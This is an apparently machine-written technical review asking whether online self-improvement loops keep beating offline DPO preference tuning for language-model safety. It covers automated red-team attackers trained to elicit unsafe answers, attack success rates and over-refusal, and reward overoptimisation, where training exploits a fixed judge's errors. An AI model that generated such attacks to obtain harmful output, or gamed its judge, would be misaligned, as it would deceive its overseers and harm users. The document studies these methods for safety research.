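# Online self-improvement loops and offline preference tuning for language model safety: does the advantage keep growing?

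## What online loops and offline preference tuning are

Offline preference tuning and online self-improvement loops are two ways of training a language model to answer safely. A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular restraint. A second, much smaller stage of training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Safety training is part of this second stage, and it should produce a model that refuses to help with fraud or weapons but still answers the many harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

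In offline preference tuning, developers collect a fixed set of judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the model on it. In an online loop, new training data keeps coming from the model's current behaviour. A program searches for prompts that make the model fail, turns the failures into training examples, retrains the model and starts searching again. The loop costs more to run and has more parts that can break. Nobody has yet established whether its safety benefit keeps growing with every round or arrives early and levels off.

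### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference tuning uses prompts that each come with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the prompt asks for something dangerous, the rejected answer might comply, while the preferred answer declines and offers any legitimate help it can. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual way of making such data, which is to sample two answers to each prompt from the starting model, have people pick the better one, and store the result. In practice, developers often reuse public collections. One that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, holds about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers from a large model whose identity they did not know.

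The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs two training runs. Developers first fit a reward model, which learns to predict the human verdicts as a score, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best possible model under that two-part objective has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by a constant β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the same formula gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. The separate reward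 model drops out, and what remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The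 constant $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the model to the reference, and Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

For example, one pair might have log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected answer partway through training. At that point, the model gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability the reference gave it, and the rejected answer about 37% of its reference probability. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.3. The logistic function turns 0.3 into 0.574, and the negative logarithm of 0.574 is a loss of about 0.554. The loss on this pair was 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has made some progress but has a good deal left to make.

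Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight makes this update larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. For the pair above, the weight is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. If the two log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues report that a cruder loss without this weighting could make the model repeat one word over and over.

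This calculation considers only two answers already in the dataset. Training keeps pushing down the rejected answer even if the model stopped giving it long ago. The model may also have picked up a new bad habit, but the loss has no term for it unless some pair in the dataset contains that habit. These are the usual reasons for using fresh data.

### One round of a safety loop

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) built a loop that illustrates the components. They first removed the existing safety training from four small models of one to two billion parameters, so that any safety that appeared afterwards came from the loop.

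Each round begins with a search for failures. The program draws 1,000 prompts from a pool that initially holds 12,400 harmful requests. One helper model rewrites them into new requests, a second makes the harmful purpose less obvious, and a filter discards near-copies. The target model, in its current state, then gives several answers to each prompt. Two other models, called judges, score the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and these scores supply the training signal.

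The program trains the helper models on prompts that drew at least one answer scored as both unsafe and helpful, so the attacks adapt to the target. It also uses the scores to build preference pairs. It ranks the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps a pair if the two answers differ enough on either score, and stores a safety margin with it. Once there are 1,000 pairs, the target model is trained on them using a multi-objective variant of DPO that weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01. The next round attacks the retrained model.

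Saha and colleagues ran 15 search rounds, during which each of the four models went through five to eight retraining stages. Search rounds and training rounds are therefore different units even within one study, so a report that a loop levelled off after round three could refer to either.

### From one-shot to fully online

The answers in that loop are on-policy data, meaning they are sampled from the current version of the model being trained. They are on-policy only when they are collected. The model changes as soon as it starts learning from its 1,000 pairs, so the pairs become increasingly outdated until the next batch.

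*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies this staleness by changing *s*, the number of training steps between updates to the model that writes the answers. Training is offline when *s* = ∞, because that model never changes, and fully online when *s* = 1, because it is updated after every step. The paper also tests semi-online training, with updates every 5, 10 and 100 steps. Larger values of *s* make it easier for many machines to write answers in parallel, because they don't have to wait for the newest weights before generating the next batch.

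Offline preference tuning can use fixed pairs from different sources. A developer can sample the pairs from the model about to be trained, in which case the data start on-policy and become less so as training changes the model, or download pairs that another model wrote years ago.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest experimental comparison of the two methods. Its online and offline runs use the same loss function, prompts and list of settings, and differ only in where the answers come from. The online run needs a model to rank its new answers, and Tang and colleagues train that model on the same human-labelled pairs that the offline run learns from directly. The online run therefore receives no additional human judgements, so any advantage must come from applying the existing ones to new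 answers.

### Four things a loop can refresh

Answers are only one of the parts that a loop may renew. The others are the attack prompts, the judge and the training recipe.

The attacker is a model that writes prompts meant to cause unsafe answers, and the defender is the model that trains to withstand them. Attacks, too, can be more or less fresh. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares three attackers: a frozen language model working from instructions, the same kind of frozen model that can also query the defender and refine its attempts, and an attacker that trains alongside its defenders. Training the two sides against each other is called self-play. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a single model takes both roles, and an outside judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (a severe violation). A higher score raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's. *Safin-1.5* (2026) points out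 that collecting attacks again for each new version of the model also catches weaknesses that earlier rounds of safety training introduced. A dataset gathered in advance could not cover those weaknesses.

Most loops keep the judge fixed. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrain it in turn with the attacker and the defender, arguing that harm depends too much on context for a fixed judge to stay reliable for long. Their judge learns from labels chosen by majority vote among separate expert models. Because the judge changes, scores from different rounds are not quite comparable, so comparing rounds requires a second, fixed judge. When they test their attacker, Tan and colleagues use an outside model, GPT-5.2, to decide which attacks succeeded.

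The recipe covers every choice about how to turn the failures into an update, including which attacks to train on, which training method to use, how much ordinary material to mix in, and what learning rate to set. In *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an automated search makes these choices afresh each round. Small pilot runs test combinations of attack source and training method, the promising ones get full-scale training, and the safest model that passes a usefulness check becomes the next target. The search procedure and the evaluation stay the same throughout. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacker–defender loops, which renew the data but repeat one training procedure.

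| Method | Prompts | Answers | Judge | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, offline DPO | fixed | fixed | none after labelling | fixed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online and online | fixed | refreshed | fixed | fixed |
| Saha and colleagues | refreshed | refreshed | fixed | fixed |
| Tan and colleagues | refreshed | refreshed | refreshed | fixed |
| Zheng and colleagues | refreshed | refreshed | fixed | refreshed |

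Much of the disagreement about loops comes from applying results from one row of this table to another. It is unsurprising if a loop over fixed prompts stops improving the model after a few refreshes, because a finite list of prompts can expose only so many failures. We can infer little from this about a loop whose attacker keeps changing. Likewise, if a model keeps getting safer in a loop with a retrained attacker and a new recipe each round, fresh answers may account for only a small part of the improvement.

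### What counts as safer

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw an unsafe answer. If 46 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 4.6%, and lower is safer. The rate depends on which attacks are used, which model is attacked and which judge decides whether an answer is unsafe. In Tan and colleagues' project, the largest attacker's success rate against one unchanged model climbed from about 22% to 68% over training, which shows that the attacker improved. The attack success rate against the largest defender on a public set of attacks fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, which shows that the defender became safer against those attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that aren't comparable.

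Loops are especially prone to this. The attack success rate logged during training comes from testing the newest attacker against the newest defender, so if both improve at the same pace, the rate stays flat even as the defender gets much safer. Measuring that progress requires a fixed set of attacks. A fixed set of old attacks can also measure forgetting, which *DACE* (2026) defines as the average rise in success rate, between an earlier round and a later one, on the attacks from the earlier round.

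A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless, so safety studies also track over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues measure it as the share of benign but alarming-looking questions that a model answers in full. In their tests on a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, MAGIC, an attacker–defender scheme included for comparison, cut attack success on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 85% to 9%, but it also cut full answers to harmless questions from 96% to 84%. Tan and colleagues instead account for over-refusal in the training reward, which gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

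Held-out attacks are attacks of a kind or source absent from training. They matter because a model can learn the surface features of its training attacks without learning much about harm. Some held-out attacks differ more from the training attacks than others. Zheng and colleagues drew their training requests from one portion of WildJailbreak. They tested on another portion of it, on HarmBench, a separate benchmark kept out of training, and on X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several turns of conversation and was never used in training. Training cut the same Ministral model's failure rate from 85% to 2.6% on WildJailbreak, from 54% to 3.0% on HarmBench, and from 100% to 27.7% on X-Teaming. These figures come from single runs. The model would seem about ten times safer from the WildJailbreak result alone than from the X-Teaming result.

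### The gap and its three shapes

With these terms the question can be put exactly. Let $F_{\text{off}}(b)$ be the failure rate of the offline model after its developers have spent a budget $b$, and $F_{\text{loop}}(b)$ the failure rate of the loop's model at the same budget. Failure rate here means attack success rate on held-out attacks, with over-refusal at the same level in both models. The gap is

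$$G(b) = F_{\text{off}}(b) - F_{\text{loop}}(b)$$

and it is positive when the loop is safer. The question is what $G$ does as $b$ grows.

"The same budget" means equal amounts of labels, judge calls and computation, which is a demanding condition. Saha and colleagues plot their loop stage by stage against a horizontal line, which marks a model trained once on about 70,000 fixed, human-labelled pairs. The comparison favours the offline model on training pairs, since the loop used 6 to 11 times less data. It favours the loop on judge calls, because the loop sampled several answers to as many as 1,000 prompts in each of 15 rounds and had two models score every answer. Any improvement in the loop also looks like a growing lead, because the offline model's budget never increases. Tang and colleagues instead match the methods on KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's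 answers from those of the starting model. They say this leaves out differences in computation.

When the two methods are fairly matched, the gap between them can follow three broad patterns. The failure rates below are invented percentages, with the gap in brackets.

| Budget spent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tuning | 30 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Loop with a growing gap | 25 (5) | 14 (8) | 6 (11) | 1 (13) |
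| Loop with a constant lead | 20 (10) | 12 (10) | 7 (10) | 4 (10) |
| Loop with a closing gap | 15 (15) | 11 (11) | 9 (8) | 8 (6) |

All three loops improve at every step and beat offline tuning at every step. The loop whose lead over offline tuning shrinks looks best at the first budget, but the ranking of the three loops is reversed at four times that budget, so a study limited to the first budget would miss the reversal.

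A loop can keep improving while its lead shrinks, because over any stretch of spending the lead changes by the loop's improvement minus the offline method's. In the last row, the loop gains 7 points between the first budget and the fourth, offline tuning gains 16, and the lead falls by 9. A plausible explanation is that a loop searches for the current model's failures, so it is likely to fix the common ones early and spend its later rounds on rare ones that cost more to find. A fixed dataset covers the common failures more slowly, but it does cover them as developers enlarge it. The lead is also limited by how many failures remain, since once offline tuning has brought failures down to 3%, no loop can lead by more than 3 points. When failures are this rare, the ratio of the two failure rates may be more informative than the difference. If offline tuning's failure rate falls from 20% to 2%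 and the loop's falls from 10% to 1%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, but the loop still fails half as often.

A plateau is the point after which further rounds of the loop bring no measurable safety gain at unchanged usefulness. Zheng and colleagues use a similar condition to stop their loop, which ends when no candidate update is safer than the current model while keeping instruction-following and willingness to answer harmless questions within a set tolerance of the original model's. A plateau is a property of the loop alone, so whether the loop then keeps its lead depends on offline tuning. The lead lasts indefinitely if offline tuning has stalled too, but shrinks if offline tuning is still improving.

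## Theory: fresh data, imperfect judges and training on one's own output

How soon offline tuning stalls depends on how well the answers in its fixed pairs represent those the trained model might later give. Theorists call this coverage, and the best-developed argument for online data is based on it. However, an online loop can learn only what its judge can recognise, and a model that trains on its own output can amplify its own mistakes.

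### What a fixed dataset has to contain

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback as two routes to the same goal, a high reward at a small KL divergence from the reference model. In their set-up, prompts come from one fixed distribution, the reference model writes both answers of each pair, and a hidden reward with a finite maximum determines which answer people tend to prefer. Their strictest condition, global coverage, is that a single constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

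$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every possible model $\pi$, where the maximum runs over all prompts that can occur and all answers to them. Some model puts all its probability on any answer one cares to name, so the reference model has to give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. The constant therefore cannot be smaller than the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ answers that are just ten pieces long.

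Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition, because without it a model can fit the data almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad. Their counterexample has one prompt and three answers, of which the reference model gives only two. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that DPO estimates the reward of both those answers 0.01 too low. Each then gets about 90.5% of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third answer, which no pair in the dataset contains. The DPO loss stays the same, because lowering both log-ratios by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. If the third answer is a detailed reply to a dangerous request, the model has become less safe with no increase in training loss.

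An online method draws samples from the model in training, so the third answer appears among them and counts toward the KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the online model's KL divergence from the reference stays below $2R'/\beta$. The reference model then has to cover only the models within that distance, a condition they call local coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's own answers. The gap between DPO and the best model is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the gap for the online method is at most of order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. $C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller, but Song and colleagues warn that it can still grow exponentially with the permitted distance.

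The $10^{47}$ should not be taken too literally, because real models generalise between similar answers. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO correctly raises the probability of a best answer that was missing from the data. Offline safety training works as well as it does because a few thousand refusals also teach the model something about requests that are not in the training data. The theory identifies where no data back this generalisation, but it does not predict how often the generalisation fails.

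"Online" also has a narrower meaning in these proofs than in a safety loop, because the reward model learns once from the fixed pairs and receives no new judgements. Song and colleagues tested how much fresh sampling can help even without scores. Their hybrid runs DPO on the fixed pairs and uses new samples only to measure the KL divergence. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate (the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a comparison summary) from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of full online reinforcement learning.

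*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends the argument to loops that do get new judgements, for instance from an AI judge. Offline error shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is a coverage constant. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and $C$ stays fixed because the same reference model wrote all the answers. In on-policy DPO, even without a special exploration method, a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs is enough to train the model to write answers with better coverage, so $C$ is smaller for the next batch.

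This is the closest the literature comes to a proof that a loop's advantage compounds. It supports a growing ratio between the two errors more than a growing gap, because both errors approach zero. The argument also assumes reliable feedback on every new batch.

Neither result covers an attacker. The maximum in the coverage condition is taken over prompts that the fixed distribution can produce, but an attacker looks for prompts that the distribution makes rare or omits. Even a small coverage constant guarantees nothing on those prompts. Refreshing the prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much for safety as refreshing the answers, though the coverage theorems do not prove this. Models that treat attacker and defender as players in a game address attacks directly.

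### When online training should not win

A simple objection is that a reward model trained on the fixed pairs adds no information when it scores new samples. Its scores come from the original judgements and can only lose information from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this objection in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that online and offline tuning arrive at the same solutions, regardless of coverage or the number of pairs, if the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same set of reward functions and both optimisations run to completion.

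That seems to contradict Song and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Swamy's paper, but the two results rest on different assumptions. The separation Song and colleagues find between online and offline methods depends on a reward model with bounded scores, and they concede that an online method with unbounded scores could fail on the same three-answer example. DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio, is unbounded. Developers who train online routinely clip or normalise their scores, so the bounded case is the realistic one.

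Swamy and colleagues still found a gap when they tried to reproduce the conditions of their theorem. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, preference pairs and DPO optimiser for online and offline training. In the online version, a reward model trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant whatever fraction of the pairs they used.

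They then tried to refute the usual explanations. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, although more samples should have helped more if they worked simply by making optimisation easier. Coverage can't fully explain the gap between online and offline training either, since both used the same regularisation and earlier attempts to add a KL penalty to DPO had closed only part of the gap.

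The remaining explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for producing one. A reward model can learn the simpler rule from relatively few preference pairs. Online training then searches only among language models that do well by some simple rule, whereas offline tuning searches among all of them. In support, Swamy and colleagues report that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose among the language model's answers about as well as a reward model of equal size.

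The hypothesis also predicts when the advantage of online training should disappear, and two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly harder than judging one, and online training gained only about one point. The second replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L amounts to knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gained nothing in this case, although the model still had room to improve, since an extra pass of offline training helped slightly.

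Some parts of safety training resemble writing long summaries, and others resemble writing two-word ones. A stock refusal is about as easy to write as to recognise. If the right response to a blatant request is always the same short refusal, then under this theory online training should gain little over offline tuning on the same judgements. The expected advantage is larger where the model has to work out which part of a request it can help with, or keep track of a long conversation. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online and offline training to widen on multi-turn and agentic tasks, though they had not tested this. When a plainly hostile request comes in an unfamiliar disguise, the harder part may be recognising it, in which case judging a response would be no easier than writing one.

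The hypothesis also implies that, in principle, the advantage should disappear as the budget grows, because with unlimited data the pairs would determine the right answer everywhere and a judge would add nothing. The constant gap of 10 to 12 points suggests that summarisation datasets are far too small for this to happen. The information argument does not apply to a loop that collects new judgements, because these add information that the fixed pairs do not contain.

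### The peak set by a fixed judge

Even a judge that is easier to learn than the right behaviour makes errors, and training can exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using 100,000 comparisons it had labelled. They then trained a language model to score well on one of these smaller models and recorded its gold score during training.

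The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's own score kept climbing. This is overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}$$

where the logarithm is natural and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to fit for each reward model. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) The constant $\alpha$ sets how much true reward each unit of distance brings early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the judge becomes misleading as the answers move away from those it learned on.

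The true reward $R$ peaks where its derivative, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, is zero, which gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting this into the formula gives $R = \beta d$ at the peak. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, $\log d$ is about 2.33, so the peak lies at a distance of about 10.3, where the true reward is about 3.1.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
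|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early. The model reaches 84% of its maximum reward at less than half the peak distance, and it has lost the entire gain by 2.7 times the peak distance. A developer who stops near the peak, where reward is flat, would see a plateau, while one who watches only the judge's score would see steady progress throughout.

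Better judges delay the decline. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as it grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model did not peak noticeably earlier or later. A KL penalty only made the model stop sooner on the same curve. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a nearly universal pattern for a fixed learned judge, in which the judge's score almost always improves but true quality improves only at first.

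Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in DPO, which has no separate judge, and in two related offline methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise, with seven settings of the constant that ties the model to its reference, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Loosely tied models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. Gao's formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results support a hump more strongly than they support the logarithm in Gao's formula. The largest model declined least, and almost not at all with one of the methods.

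The cause is again linked to coverage. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is then at its minimum for a model that gives A and B half the time each, but also for a model that always gives some third answer C. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many such solutions exist under fairly mild conditions. They also observed small networks drift towards unseen answers in a toy problem with a single preference pair. Performance therefore peaks under both online loops and offline tuning, and the gap between them depends on which peaks first.

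### What relabelling can change

Repeating the rounds does not by itself move the peak. A loop that samples new answers each round but scores them with the same judge stays on the same curve, and it can move far along it if each round measures its KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. Saha and colleagues' loop is in this position because it used the same two judges for 15 search rounds. Those judges were general language models, not small reward models fitted to one dataset, so the peak may lie far beyond what the loop reached, but we cannot tell from Gao's curve.

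The position changes if someone collects fresh judgements on the current model's answers and refits the judge. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Relabelling adds $\beta d \log k$. At the example's distance of 10.3, one judge yields 3.1, two yield 5.2, three yield 6.5 and four yield 7.4. At a fixed distance, each additional refit therefore adds less than the one before. But the peak's distance and height both grow in proportion to $k$, because each round can reach a peak of its own. Four rounds would reach about 12.4 at a distance of 41. Theory therefore predicts a levelling-off if the developer holds the total distance fixed, but not if the developer lets it grow with $k$.

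That second reading does not show that loops improve without end. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so that the tenth refit is as useful as the first, which is the point in dispute. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail above some number of rounds. Refitting also does not correct the errors they associate with $\alpha$, such as noise in the judge's scores.

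*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the iterated case in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the judges came closer to the gold model, so relabelling works in the direction Gao and colleagues predicted, but the improvements began to plateau after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise. These simulations concern general answer quality. Prompts that adapt to the model might keep providing useful new training data for the judge for longer.

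Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of judgements can support at all. Their answer is roughly

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The upper limit holds however one uses the comparisons, including for online training against a reward model fitted to them. Sampling more answers and moving further from the start raises $K$, but once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$ it buys nothing. Extra comparisons bring little either. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by 15%, the next tenfold increase by 12%, and the one after that by 10%.

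They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When labels were free of noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model they could not tell the two apart. Straight-line growth fitted badly in every case. They selected among sampled answers and did not train a language model, so the test tells us more about the value of the judgements than about how any training method behaves.

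This means that the returns to offline tuning flatten severely as the dataset grows. Whether the same is true of a loop is an open question. The proof assumes that the answers to compare are chosen without any knowledge of their rewards, whereas a safety loop looks for answers that fail and collects judgements on those. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of adaptive collection among the problems still to solve. Their reward is also an average over ordinary prompts with bell-shaped scores. An attacker is interested in the few worst answers, which can improve quickly or not at all while the average improves slowly.

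### Training without an outside judge

Outside judgements cost money, so it is tempting to let the model judge itself. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also uses the term "generation–verification gap", but for a measurable quantity, the improvement in a model's answers when only those it rates highly are kept. If the gap is zero or negative, self-training has no improvement to learn from. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the relative gap for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model was 7.5% with a multiple-choice form of self-checking. For the 14-billion-parameter model of the same family it was −6.1%, meaning that selection made the answers worse, but it rose to +1.8% when the model reasoned step by step before judging. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing from any method. Evidently, size alone does not make a model a useful judge of itself, and the form of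 the check matters a good deal.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes successful self-training as sharpening. The model has a self-reward, a score for how certain it is of an answer, and training shifts probability towards the answers that score highest. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones. If the self-reward is the answer's probability, sharpening raises the right answer to 100%. The model already had the knowledge, and training only made it easier to elicit. If a single wrong answer has 40% instead and the right one has 30%, the same procedure reduces the right answer to 0%. In both cases, sharpening ends when the model always gives the answer that was most likely at the start, so the gain is finite.

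The account assumes that the answers a model is most certain of also tend to be its best. This is reasonable in arithmetic, where wrong answers vary and correct answers agree. It is a poor assumption under attack, because a successful attack makes the unsafe answer likely, and a self-reward based on probability then favours that answer. Having the model grade the answer separately, without the text of the attack, is more promising, but this works only for harm that the model can recognise even after producing it.

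### Model collapse and the judge's centre

Training a model repeatedly on its own output also risks model collapse, in which errors build up over generations until the model is useless. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses this for linear models, where the mathematics is tractable. Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, which adds some estimation error. If every generation replaces the data of the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after a hundred generations it is a hundred times the error after one.

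If the data accumulate instead, so that each round trains on the original human data and all earlier output, the error stays below a fixed limit. In a rough calculation, the data from round $i$ make up about $1/i$ of the training set when they arrive, and they add squared error in proportion to the square of that share. The total is then proportional to $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. If each round discards the old data but generates more synthetic data than the last, the error still grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

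Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. As data accumulate, the human share falls towards zero, and some theorists maintain that almost any lasting share of synthetic data degrades the model. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that one influential condition, which keeps the human share above zero, is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. More importantly for safety loops, the accumulation result only limits how much worse a model can get, and does not show that a model can become better than the data it started with.

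The collapse theorems describe a model that imitates unfiltered samples. In a safety loop, a judge selects the answers to imitate, and DPO also learns from the rejected ones, which removes much of the error that would otherwise accumulate. However, many loops discard old attacks and answers when a new round begins, as in the replacement regime.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies retraining on synthetic data that a verifier has filtered. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges to what the paper calls the verifier's knowledge centre, the point that the verifier's judgement favours. The model keeps improving towards the truth if that centre coincides with it, but if the verifier is strongly biased, retraining makes the model worse and may end in collapse.

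In a made-up example, the ideal behaviour is 10, the verifier's centre is 8, and each round halves the distance between the model and that centre. A model that starts at 0 moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, gaining less each round and levelling off at 8. A better model that starts at 9.5 gets worse every round, falling to 8.75 and then 8.4. The same verifier can therefore improve a weak model and make a strong one worse, which is a reason for caution about loops that have succeeded only on small models with their safety training removed.

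In safety training, the concern is a judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of harmful answer or consistently favors refusing a certain kind of harmless request. Fresh attacks can't correct either bias, because the judge scores the new answers with the same errors. Correcting it requires information from outside the loop: new human labels, a different judge, or evidence of the consequences of the model's answers.

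## Theory: safety training as a game between attacker and defender

The coverage theorems take the prompts as given, whereas a safety loop trains against an attacker that chooses them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this attacker. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan, so a defender's strategy covers the answers to every possible prompt, including prompts that nobody sends. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, because anyone who favours rock will lose to an opponent who notices and plays paper.

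### What an equilibrium guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat safety training as a game of this kind. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model in both roles. In the idealised version, the attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes an answer $y_D$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. Training pushes the defender towards high scores and the attacker towards low ones:

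$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\big]$$

An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a bare refusal scores exactly 0. According to the paper's Theorem 1, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose a defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that sent this prompt every time would hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it could improve by switching, so the defender's score at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

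"Safe" in this theorem means that the judge scores the answer as safe, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge.

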